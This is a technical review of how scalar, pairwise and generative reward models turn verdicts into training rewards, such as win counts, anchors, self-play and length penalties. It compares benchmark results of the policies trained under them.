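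Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair. A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 of the 24 votes. The ranking C, A, B agrees with 14, and the other four agree with at most 12. The rule therefore chooses A, B, C and overrules the closest verdict, C's win over A.

Checking every ranking becomes impractical as the number of responses grows, since eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings and 16 have about 21 trillion. Wang and colleagues instead use a greedy method that fixes the order of one pair at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any verdict that would complete a cycle. In the example, it fixes A over B and then B over C, which places A over C. This method doesn't always find the ranking that agrees most with the verdicts, but it needs no further judge calls.

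The method depends on having several votes per pair. With only one, every verdict in a three-way cycle has the same weight, so the Kemeny rule gives no basis for overruling one rather than another.

Removing this step lowered the trained policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The judges' verdicts evidently contained enough cycles to affect the score. The experiment doesn't show whether these cycles came from human preferences or from judging errors.

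### What ranking-based rewards did for the policy

Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative judges from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 human preference labels from HelpSteer3. The generative judges also learned from the raters' written explanations, which a scalar model cannot output. For the policy, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a short SFT stage, then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts with eight responses each. The policy wrote reasoning before each response, but the judges saw only the final response. The table gives the results with 8-billion-parameter judges, along with the numbers of calls calculated from the settings.

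| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT policy) | – | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar judge | 8 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Generative, token probability | 8 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Generative, win counts | 28 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Generative, win counts, 8 votes and cycle-breaking | 224 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
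| Generative, anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Generative, anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

With token probabilities, the generative judge was hardly better than the scalar one. The policy trained with it scored 2.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly lower on WildBench (a benchmark of real users' requests) and MATH-500. Switching the same judge to win counts added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, 8.3 on WildBench and 5.2 on MATH-500. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so sampling error could explain a good part of the 2.9-point difference. But win counts also beat token probabilities on AlpacaEval 2 with smaller judges, with a policy that didn't write reasoning, and with a Qwen2.5-7B policy.

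How the reward was constructed mattered as much as the size of the judge. The policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge and win counts scored 36.4 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the 35.8 scored by the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge and token probabilities.

Only the generative judges were trained on the written explanations, so some of their advantage over the scalar judges may come from better training data. The comparison among the generative rows doesn't have this problem, because they all use the same judge.

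Wang and colleagues also tested whether win counts helped only because the judge ran more often. With 3-billion-parameter judges, they gave the single-reference method as many judge calls as RRC. A majority vote over the repeated verdicts scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and averaging the probabilities scored 30.1, compared with 36.4 for win counts and 35.8 for anchors. Repeating a comparison with one reference makes that verdict more certain but doesn't show where the response stands among several others, which requires comparing it with them.

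Voting improved both versions by one to two points on AlpacaEval 2, but when the policy didn't write reasoning, it raised the win-count score by only 0.2 points and lowered the anchor score by 0.4. Some or all of the gain for win counts may also come from cycle-breaking, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the same run. If the 1.9-point loss from removing cycle-breaking is relative to the 40.0 in the table, voting alone would have scored about 38.1, no better than one verdict per pair. Adding anchors helped most up to about 8 or 16, and using 256 did no better than using fewer.

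The training times are hard to reconcile with the numbers of calls. Anchors with eight votes needed 18 times as many calls as plain win counts but finished 1.4 hours sooner. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped judging with policy training. That could keep much of the judging from adding to the total time, but it doesn't explain why the run with more calls finished first. The times suggest that pairwise rewards are practical at this scale, but are a poor guide to which version needs less compute.

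### Nemotron: from a circle back to all pairs

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using a pairwise judge to train a model for release. The policy has about 32 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The judge is a thinking model with 235 billion parameters, built from Qwen3. It reasons about both responses, gives each a helpfulness score h from 1 to 5, and then gives the pair a ranking score s from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

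NVIDIA trained the judge with reinforcement learning on human ratings. The reward drops by the error in each of the three numbers, and by another 10 points if the output has the wrong format. The judge therefore gets partial credit for being nearly right, which it wouldn't if the reward depended only on naming the winner. NVIDIA included every pair in both orders in the training data to reduce position bias.

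The policy generated 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per step. Comparing all pairs would have taken 15,360 judge calls. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses to each prompt in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which took 2,048 calls. Every response appeared once in first position and once in second, and its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

Comparing responses in a circle works because the judge outputs scores as well as a winner. If NVIDIA had used win counts instead, each response could have had only zero, one or two wins, and a mediocre response between two bad ones would have received the maximum. A helpfulness score depends less on the neighboring responses, although the judge still takes them as input.

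If both responses in a pair get the same helpfulness score, the ranking score breaks the tie:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+(3.5-s),\qquad h_j\leftarrow h_j+(s-3.5)$$

If two responses both have a helpfulness score of 4 and their ranking score is 3, which means a slight preference for the first, their final scores are 4.5 and 3.5.

NVIDIA found that the policy's output quickly became longer during training. Most of the growth was in its reasoning, which the judge never saw, so the judge's length bias was not the direct cause. The policy had apparently learned that thinking longer earned better scores, even on chat prompts that didn't require it. NVIDIA added a length adjustment, computed within each group of 16 responses:

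$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\qquad R_i=R_i^{\text{base}}+0.5\,\big(w_i-\bar w\big)$$

Here ℓ_i is the length of response i, R_i^base is its average helpfulness score, and w̄ is the group's average w. The shortest response has a w of 1 and the longest has a w of 0. NVIDIA applied this adjustment separately to the reasoning and the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer also got a bonus of 0.5, but only if their base reward was in the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30 percent during training, with no loss of accuracy.

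So a length penalty is no longer a reason to prefer a scalar judge, because subtracting one is just as easy once a developer has turned the pairwise verdicts into numbers. NVIDIA's version compares lengths only among responses to the same prompt, so it also adapts to the prompt, while Dong and colleagues' fixed penalty per character lowers the score of every long answer, even when the question needs one.

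The next year, another NVIDIA team went back to comparing all 120 pairs for each prompt, "to ensure the training signals are of high quality". In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from the same base model, using the same length controls and a judge built from the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. If the errors in different matches were independent, averaging 15 scores instead of two would cut the noise in a response's reward by a factor of about 2.7, for 7.5 times as many calls. The real improvement is probably smaller, because a judge's error about a response in one match is likely to recur in others.

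This was practical for Yang and colleagues partly because the stage was short, at about 30 steps or roughly 460,000 comparisons. That is fewer than the number of scalar scores in Dong and colleagues' three rounds, although each comparison with a very large thinking judge takes far more compute. In describing this stage, they report no test of the circle against all pairs. Their model scored much higher on Arena-Hard v2 than Nemotron 3 Nano (83.5 against 67.7), but nearly every other stage of training had changed too, so we can't tell from the scores whether the extra comparisons helped.

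### Pointwise scores with written reasoning

Another way to reduce compute is to keep the written reasoning but drop the pairwise comparisons. Song and colleagues trained a pointwise judge, IRPM, that reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. Like a scalar model, it needs only one call per response.

IRPM learns from ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of the chosen response and four of the rejected one, each with a score. A critique of the chosen response earns +1 if its score is higher than the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is lower than the chosen response's average. When raters found the chosen response "much better", the gap must be a full point. GRPO then updates the judge, comparing each critique only with the other critiques of the same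 response.

Song and colleagues first derived a softer reward from the Bradley-Terry model, using the sigmoid of the score differences, but training with it collapsed. The judge could always increase its reward by widening the gap between scores, even after it had the order right, and its scores drifted toward the extremes. The simpler comparison with an average avoids this problem because a critique that clears the threshold gets no extra reward for a more extreme score.

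They compared IRPM with a scalar judge and a pairwise generative judge, all trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 21,000 pairs. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the scalar judge scored 71.6 percent, IRPM 77.1 and the pairwise judge 77.7. The pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench and IRPM on JudgeBench. These results also weaken Dong and colleagues' argument that a scalar judge is accurate enough, since both generative judges scored well above the scalar one. The written critique accounts for part of IRPM's accuracy. Training an 8-billion-parameter version to output only a score lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

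The next table gives the time that each judge needed on the same hardware. The pairwise judge uses the RM-R1 method.

| Judge | Training the judge (hours) | Training the policy (hours) | Total (hours) | Judge time per policy step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 | 38 | 59 | 133 |
| Pairwise, thinking | 60 | 108 | 168 | 560 |
| Pointwise, thinking (IRPM) | 82 | 47 | 129 | 210 |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise judge but saves 61 hours in each policy run. Policy training with IRPM takes only 9 hours longer than with the scalar judge.

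Song and colleagues also compared policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompts. Training with IRPM raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 47.9 to 54.0 percent, a better result than with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar judge from 2024, or RRM-32B, a pairwise judge. RRM compared each of eight responses with four others, making 32 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once. IRPM overtook the pairwise RM-R1 only with four votes per response, when it reached 56.6 percent using about the same computation. A pointwise judge therefore seems to lose some quality when it runs only once per response, and to recover it when it uses as much computation as a pairwise one.

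Voting also reduces ties. IRPM tied on 8.2 percent of benchmark pairs when it scored each response once, 2.3 percent when it averaged two scores, and 0.5 percent when it averaged eight.

### Reasoning only about the close calls

Wu and colleagues keep the pairwise format and instead reduce how much reasoning the judge writes. Their judge, F/S-RM, first gives a one-token verdict, A or B. If its confidence in that verdict is high, it stops. Otherwise, the developer's code appends the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers written reasoning and a second verdict.

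The judge reasons only when two measures of its confidence are both below their thresholds. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The second is higher when the judge gives less probability to its 20 most likely tokens other than A and B. Each threshold is the measure's average value on training pairs that the quick verdict got right. The same model handles both stages, so it doesn't have to process the prompt and responses again before reasoning.

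The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.6 percent over three benchmarks when it gave only quick verdicts, 84.2 when it always reasoned, and 84.3 when it reasoned selectively. In the selective setting, it stopped after the quick verdict on 39 percent of pairs. Those verdicts were wrong 3.8 percent of the time, and reasoning would have corrected fewer than a third of the errors.

Selective reasoning reduced the number of generated tokens only modestly, by 22.5 percent on average and by 6 percent on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks. The quick mode, which Wu and colleagues describe as scalar-style, still compares two responses rather than scoring each one separately, so it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs of 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, and about 73 of them would still involve reasoning if the benchmark rate held. In an online loop, that share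 could be higher, because responses from a single policy are often similar and close calls are more common. Wu and colleagues evaluated F/S-RM as a judge and did not use it to train a policy.

### Training on the win rate itself

The methods so far turn verdicts into rewards and then maximize the rewards as if they were ordinary scores. Nash learning treats the comparison itself as the objective. It imagines a game in which two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and the judge picks a winner. The goal is the policy with the best guaranteed win rate:

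$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. Because the game is symmetric, the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

If one response beats all the others, the solution is to write that response every time, as with a scalar reward. The solution differs when preferences form a cycle. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. A policy that always writes A loses 70 percent of its games to one that always writes C. The solution is to write each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that no opponent can win more than half the games.

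SPPO (self-play preference optimization), a method from 2024, looks for this solution by having the policy play against itself. In each round, it estimates a response's win rate against the current policy, P(y ≻ π_t), and updates

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

This has the same form as the solution to the KL-penalized objective, with the win rate as the reward, the current policy as the reference and 1/η as β. To carry out the update, SPPO samples several responses, has the judge compare them with one another, and trains the policy to minimize

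$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. With η = 5, a response that wins 80 percent of the time should become about 4.5 times as likely, and one that wins 20 percent of the time should become about 4.5 times less likely. A response that wins half the time should stay the same.

A response doesn't need a fixed score, because its win rate depends on what the policy currently writes. Suppose the policy writes B 80 percent of the time and A and C 10 percent each. A's win rate is 64 percent, B's is 50 and C's is 36, so A becomes more common. Once A is common, C starts to win and becomes more common. The policy can keep circling this way without settling, but the average of the policies over many rounds approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough.

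Self-play needs just as many comparisons, since estimating the win rates of 16 responses against one another takes the same 120 calls. It is also similar to RRC. Dividing a response's win count by the number of opponents estimates its win rate against the current policy, so GRPO with win counts already rewards what SPPO rewards. Fixed anchors change the objective to beating one particular opponent. In the example, a policy trained against anchors that were all B would learn to write A, which loses to C. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, fixed anchors did about as well as win counts or slightly better, so this weakness seems to have had little effect there.

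## Policies trained under different judges

To find out which type of judge trains the best policy, a researcher would change only the type and keep the starting policy, the prompts, the training algorithm, and the judge's size and training data the same. Few published comparisons come close to this. Most swap one existing judge for another that is usually also larger, newer or better trained.

Most comparisons also rely on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model, usually GPT-4 Turbo, picks the winner. This evaluator can share biases with the judges being compared. ArmoRM, for example, was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, so a policy trained on its labels may score well by matching GPT-4's preferences. Scores also depend on the evaluator's settings. Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 31.3 percent for their policy under the standard AlpacaEval 2 settings,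 and 37.2 percent under a configuration that agrees better with human evaluation.

### From PairRM to ArmoRM

The best-known swap comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, which introduced a training method similar to DPO but without a reference model. SimPO's implicit reward is the average log probability per token, and the loss asks the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a margin γ:

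$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a judge picked the best and worst. The first judge was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder that compares two responses without generating text. They later replaced it with ArmoRM, which is about 20 times larger.

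| Training | Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Average length, AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 1,920 | 68.7 |
| DPO | PairRM | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 1,883 | 49.8 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 2,000 | 54.5 |
| SimPO | PairRM | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 1,825 | 50.7 |
| SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 1,777 | 55.7 |

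ArmoRM's labels raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.0 points with SimPO and 7.9 with DPO. All seven other training methods that Meng and colleagues tried also did better with ArmoRM on both conversation benchmarks. Most of the Arena-Hard gains are 2 to 3 points, close to the margin of error for a single result, but it is unlikely that all nine methods improved by chance. ArmoRM's labels were clearly better, but the two judges differ so much in size that the experiment can't show whether ArmoRM's separate heads and gate contributed.

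The training settings also complicate the comparison. Meng and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 3 for the ArmoRM run, but they generally recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. They note that a β of 10 can work better for this policy, so retuning may explain part of SimPO's 9 points.

The learning rate had a larger effect than the judge. SimPO scored 53.7 at a rate of 10⁻⁶ but 44.6 at half that rate, almost the same as with PairRM's labels at the original settings. The higher rate also cut accuracy on a zero-shot version of the math test from 78.5 to 57.4 percent, while the lower one cut it only to 77.0. A difference of 9 points between two judges could therefore partly reflect how well the same learning rate suits each set of labels.

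Human votes provide some evidence that training on ArmoRM's labels improves policies. Training Gemma-2-9B-it on those labels with SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4 percent. It also raised the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Meng and colleagues did not train a PairRM version of Gemma for comparison.

### Two scalar judges in the same online loop

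SimPO's responses all came from the starting model, so any bias in the judge could affect the data in only one round. Dong and colleagues tested a different judge in a three-round loop, replacing their 8-billion-parameter scalar judge with UltraRM-13B, an older scalar judge, and keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

Using UltraRM as the judge lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.3 to 20.7 percent and the Arena-Hard score from 29.1 to 24.3. Responses became about 14 percent longer. Academic scores fell slightly, by 1.8 points on grade-school math, 0.9 on HumanEval and 0.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After three online rounds with UltraRM, the policy was therefore hardly better than one trained with offline DPO, which had reached 22.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.4 on Arena-Hard.

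UltraRM is the larger of the two judges, so size can't explain its poor results. It is built on an older model, Llama 2, and its training data included much less coding, math and safety. On RewardBench, it scored 62.4 percent on reasoning and 55.0 on safety, compared with 86.4 and 87.8 for Dong and colleagues' judge. UltraRM also had a stronger length bias. Dong and colleagues suggest that it favored code with many comments, which only looks helpful.

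This problem did not show up in the DPO loss, which was lower with UltraRM. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that UltraRM's labels were more consistent and easier to learn. A simple bias, such as a preference for longer answers, would also make labels consistent and easy to learn, so a low training loss is not evidence of a good judge.

The gap between these two scalar judges, 10.6 points, is larger than the gap between PairRM and ArmoRM.

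### Scalar and generative judges with the same training data

Hong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the type of judge. They trained scalar and generative pairwise judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same few thousand preference pairs. They then used each judge to train a policy, also from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 3,000 prompts with four responses per prompt.

Two of the generative judges write short explanations and vote four times on each pair. One learned from explanations written by people, the other from a model's. The other two are versions of Think-RM, which reasons at length before a single verdict. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2:

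| Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.5 | 31.1 | 2,296 |
| Scalar | 27.5 | 33.1 | 2,300 |
| Generative, human explanations | 31.9 | 40.3 | 2,430 |
| Generative, model explanations | 31.7 | 41.1 | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, picks a winner | 31.6 | 47.2 | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, graded verdict | 31.9 | 42.7 | 2,574 |

Much of the raw gain seems to come from length. The policy trained under the Think-RM judge that only picks a winner beat the scalar judge's policy by 14.1 points on raw win rate but by 4.1 after the length correction, a drop of about 70 percent. For the policy whose judge was trained on human explanations, the lead fell from 7.2 points to 4.4, or about 40 percent. The correction may remove too much if some longer answers were better because they contained more. But with length controlled, the policies trained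 under the four generative judges are within 0.4 points of one another, so long reasoning by the judge apparently made the policy wordier without improving it.

Hong and colleagues attribute the policies' similar results to the judges' similar accuracy. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied the prompts for policy training, a judge that gives short explanations was right 64.4 percent of the time and Think-RM 65.0 percent.

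The way they turned verdicts into rewards also changed along with the judge, but this is a smaller problem than it looks. For each pair of responses, they record a difference d_ij, which is positive if response i won. For graded verdicts, its size is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. When the judge only picks a winner, its size is 1 divided by the number of tokens of reasoning, on the theory that a judge reasons longer about close calls. A verdict that took 2,000 tokens therefore counts a quarter as much as one that took 500. With G responses per prompt, the advantage of response i is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

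$$\hat A_i=\frac{\sum_{j} d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\sum_{k,l} d_{kl}^2}}$$

If d_ij is the difference between two scalar scores, this formula gives exactly the usual GRPO advantage normalized by the group's standard deviation. The scalar and generative runs therefore used the same calculation with different inputs.

A more serious limitation is the small amount of preference data. The generative judges had at most 6,000 training examples, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that scalar judges suffer more when data is scarce. On held-out pairs from the same source, their scalar judge was right 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent for the judge trained on human explanations. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar judge, was trained on 26 million pairs, and the generative judges' 4-point advantage may not hold with that much data.

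In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the two judges from *RLHF Workflow*, one scalar and one answer-only pairwise, using the same base model and training data. The pairwise judge generally produced better policies. Their self-play method, INPO, doesn't need to estimate win rates. The current policy writes two responses, the judge picks the better one, and the loss pushes the policy to favor the winner by a fixed amount, measured against a blend of the starting and current policies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the same solution as fitting the win rates directly, so self-play can work with one judge call per pair of responses.

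INPO reached 42.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with Dong and colleagues' 31.3 and 29.1. The training algorithm changed along with the judge, so this larger difference can't be attributed to the judge alone.

In matched comparisons from 2026, the generative format itself helped less. Wang and colleagues found that a generative judge had only a small advantage over a scalar one until they turned its verdicts into win counts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policy quality peaked higher with an answer-only judge than with a thinking judge of the same size.

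### One policy, eight sources of labels

The widest comparison combines two papers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on labels from five sources. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each source scored both responses, and the researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most. As in SimPO, they generated and scored the responses only once.

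Three of the five sources used the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The first averaged the model's ratings of four qualities of each response. The second used its overall score for each response. The third used its score on a checklist written for each prompt, with items such as whether a story contains three named characters, and small programs helped check the items that code can verify. The overall and checklist scores were each an average of 25 samples.

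Chen and colleagues adopted this DPO setup in 2026 to test their judge, RightDiff, and RubricRM, a generative judge that writes criteria. Their figures for the first five sources match the earlier paper's to the decimal, so they probably copied those figures. They also describe the judge that gives an overall score as GPT-4o, but the original experiment used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

| Source of labels | Arena-Hard | Raw win rate, AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate |
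|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, scalar, 27B | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, heads and gate, 8B | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Prompted 72B model, four qualities | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Prompted 72B model, overall score | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Prompted 72B model, checklist | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| RubricRM, written criteria | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RightDiff, 4B | 53.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
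| RightDiff, 8B | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

RightDiff's 8-billion-parameter judge did best in every column, but it led the Skywork scalar judge by only 1.0 point on length-controlled win rate and 1.3 on Arena-Hard. In SimPO's results, the standard deviation of a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was about 1.4 points for policies in this range, so leads this small could easily be noise. RightDiff's judge is less than a third of Skywork's size, though it learned from judgments written by a model with 397 billion parameters.

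Chen and colleagues also say that RightDiff's policy resists length shortcuts, while other policies lose more when length is controlled. Their table gives little support for this. With length controlled, RightDiff's score drops by 4.6 points, more than any other policy's except RubricRM's. Skywork's drops by 3.3 points, and ArmoRM's rises. The starting model's score rises by 2.7 points, so training with RightDiff probably made the responses longer, but the paper doesn't report response lengths for these policies.

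The pairs may also differ between rows. A scalar judge scores each response, so a developer can keep the pairs with the largest score gaps. RightDiff's final verdict is only A or B, so it provides no gap to filter by.

The instructions given to the prompted judges made a large difference. Training on the 72-billion-parameter model's overall scores made the policy worse than the starting model on AlpacaEval. When the same model judged with a checklist, its labels raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points and the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points.

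Results also differed on IFEval, which uses programs rather than a language model to check whether a response follows instructions such as a required word count. The starting model averaged 77.3 percent. Training on Skywork's or ArmoRM's labels lowered this to 76.0, while training with the checklist raised it to 78.6. Skywork's policy scored 4.4 points higher than the checklist policy on AlpacaEval but 2.6 points lower on IFEval, so which judge looks best can depend on the test.

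### Judges that drift from the real differences

Chen and colleagues also tested RightDiff, with and without its evidence reward, on HelpSteer3 pairs where the human raters agreed. A language model turned the raters' explanations into a list of reference evidence.

| Training of the judge | Correct verdicts | Reference evidence found | Right verdict, unmatched evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
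| Plus verdict reward | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Plus verdict and evidence reward | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Over 200 training steps, the judges trained with and without the evidence reward earned similar rewards for their verdicts. But the share of matching evidence fell steadily for the judge trained on verdicts alone. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen a small improvement and missed this decline.

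Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with the verdict-only judge, so there is no direct evidence that this drift harms the policy. DPO doesn't use the judge's reasoning, so drift would matter only if it led to wrong verdicts on the policy's own responses. Running the same DPO experiment with the verdict-only judge's labels would test this.

### Type against size, data and bias

The next table compares the main swaps. Gains are in length-controlled win rate. Because they come from different policies and evaluators, only large differences between rows mean much.

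| Change of judge | Gain | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM to Dong and colleagues' scalar judge | 10.6 | Training data and base model; the better judge is smaller |
| PairRM to ArmoRM, with DPO | 7.9 | Size, training data and base model |
| Adding a length penalty to one scalar judge | 6.8 | Nothing |
| Scalar to generative, Hong and colleagues | About 4 | The generative judges also learned from written reasoning |
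| Overall score to checklist, same 72B model | 3.7 | Programs checked some items |
| Skywork 27B to RightDiff 8B | 1.0 | Size, training data and base model |

The two largest gains came with better training data, and the third largest came from correcting a bias. The clearest gain from changing the type of judge was about 4 points, in an experiment whose small dataset favored generative judges. In tests by its developers, GPM, a vector-based alternative to Bradley-Terry scores, lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1 to 5 points compared with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size trained on the same data.

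A judge's size alone is a poor guide to how much it will improve a policy. Training with a 72-billion-parameter judge made one policy worse, while DPO with the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM raised another policy's win rate by 14 points. Doubling RightDiff from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 0.9 points.

The effect of a judge also depends heavily on the policy and how its training data is generated. DPO with ArmoRM's labels raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 22.2 points in an experiment by Meng and colleagues, but raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's by only 1.9 points in one by Viswanathan and colleagues. Meng and colleagues used the best and worst of five responses, while Viswanathan and colleagues had only two, which may explain part of the difference. The prompts and evaluation settings also differed.

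## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the better judge for training

Few developers can train a policy under every candidate judge, so they usually choose one by its benchmark accuracy. This helps only if the more accurate judge also produces a better policy.

### How the three types rank

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared their gated judge, ArmoRM, with the scalar and answer-only pairwise judges from Dong and colleagues. All three use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These are their RewardBench scores:

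| Category | Scalar | Pairwise | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 65.8 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 85.7 | 89.0 |

Reasoning accounts for 1.8 of the pairwise judge's 2.1-point lead over the scalar judge. A developer whose prompts contain no math or code would gain almost nothing from using the pairwise judge. ArmoRM's lead over the scalar judge comes about equally from reasoning and from Chat Hard, which includes pairs designed to mislead a judge. However, ArmoRM also had more training data.

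That ranking has since changed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. ArmoRM scored 66.5. The highest score in the paper was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar judge with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5. It did much better than Skywork on math (89.8 against 77.6) but much worse at spotting responses that stray from the question (80.5 against 98.4). Jia and colleagues' rubric judge, running on a 235-billion-parameter model, has since reached 90.7.

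No type of judge is clearly ahead on individual users' preferences either. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets a particular user's criteria. Averaged over three topics, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.6 percent, a 7-billion-parameter scalar judge from 2024 scored 70.9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 67.7. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the responses, which may have raised its score.

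### Good at selecting, poor at training

Malik and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a judge is. They first tested best-of-n selection, in which a judge picks one of several responses from a fixed model. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and 113 judges each picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a judge's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model because stronger ones answered so many prompts correctly that the choice of judge made little difference.

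They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO under 17 scalar judges. Its average over nine tests was 54.1 before training.

| Judge's starting model and preference data | Number of judges | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu; data include Tulu's own prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor judges | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
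| Tulu; Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine judges in the first row, accuracy made no visible difference to the trained policy's score. A judge that scored 49.8 on the benchmark trained a policy that reached 60.2, while one that scored 68.7 trained a policy that reached 59.8. A very inaccurate judge does harm, but above a fairly low threshold, more accuracy didn't help.

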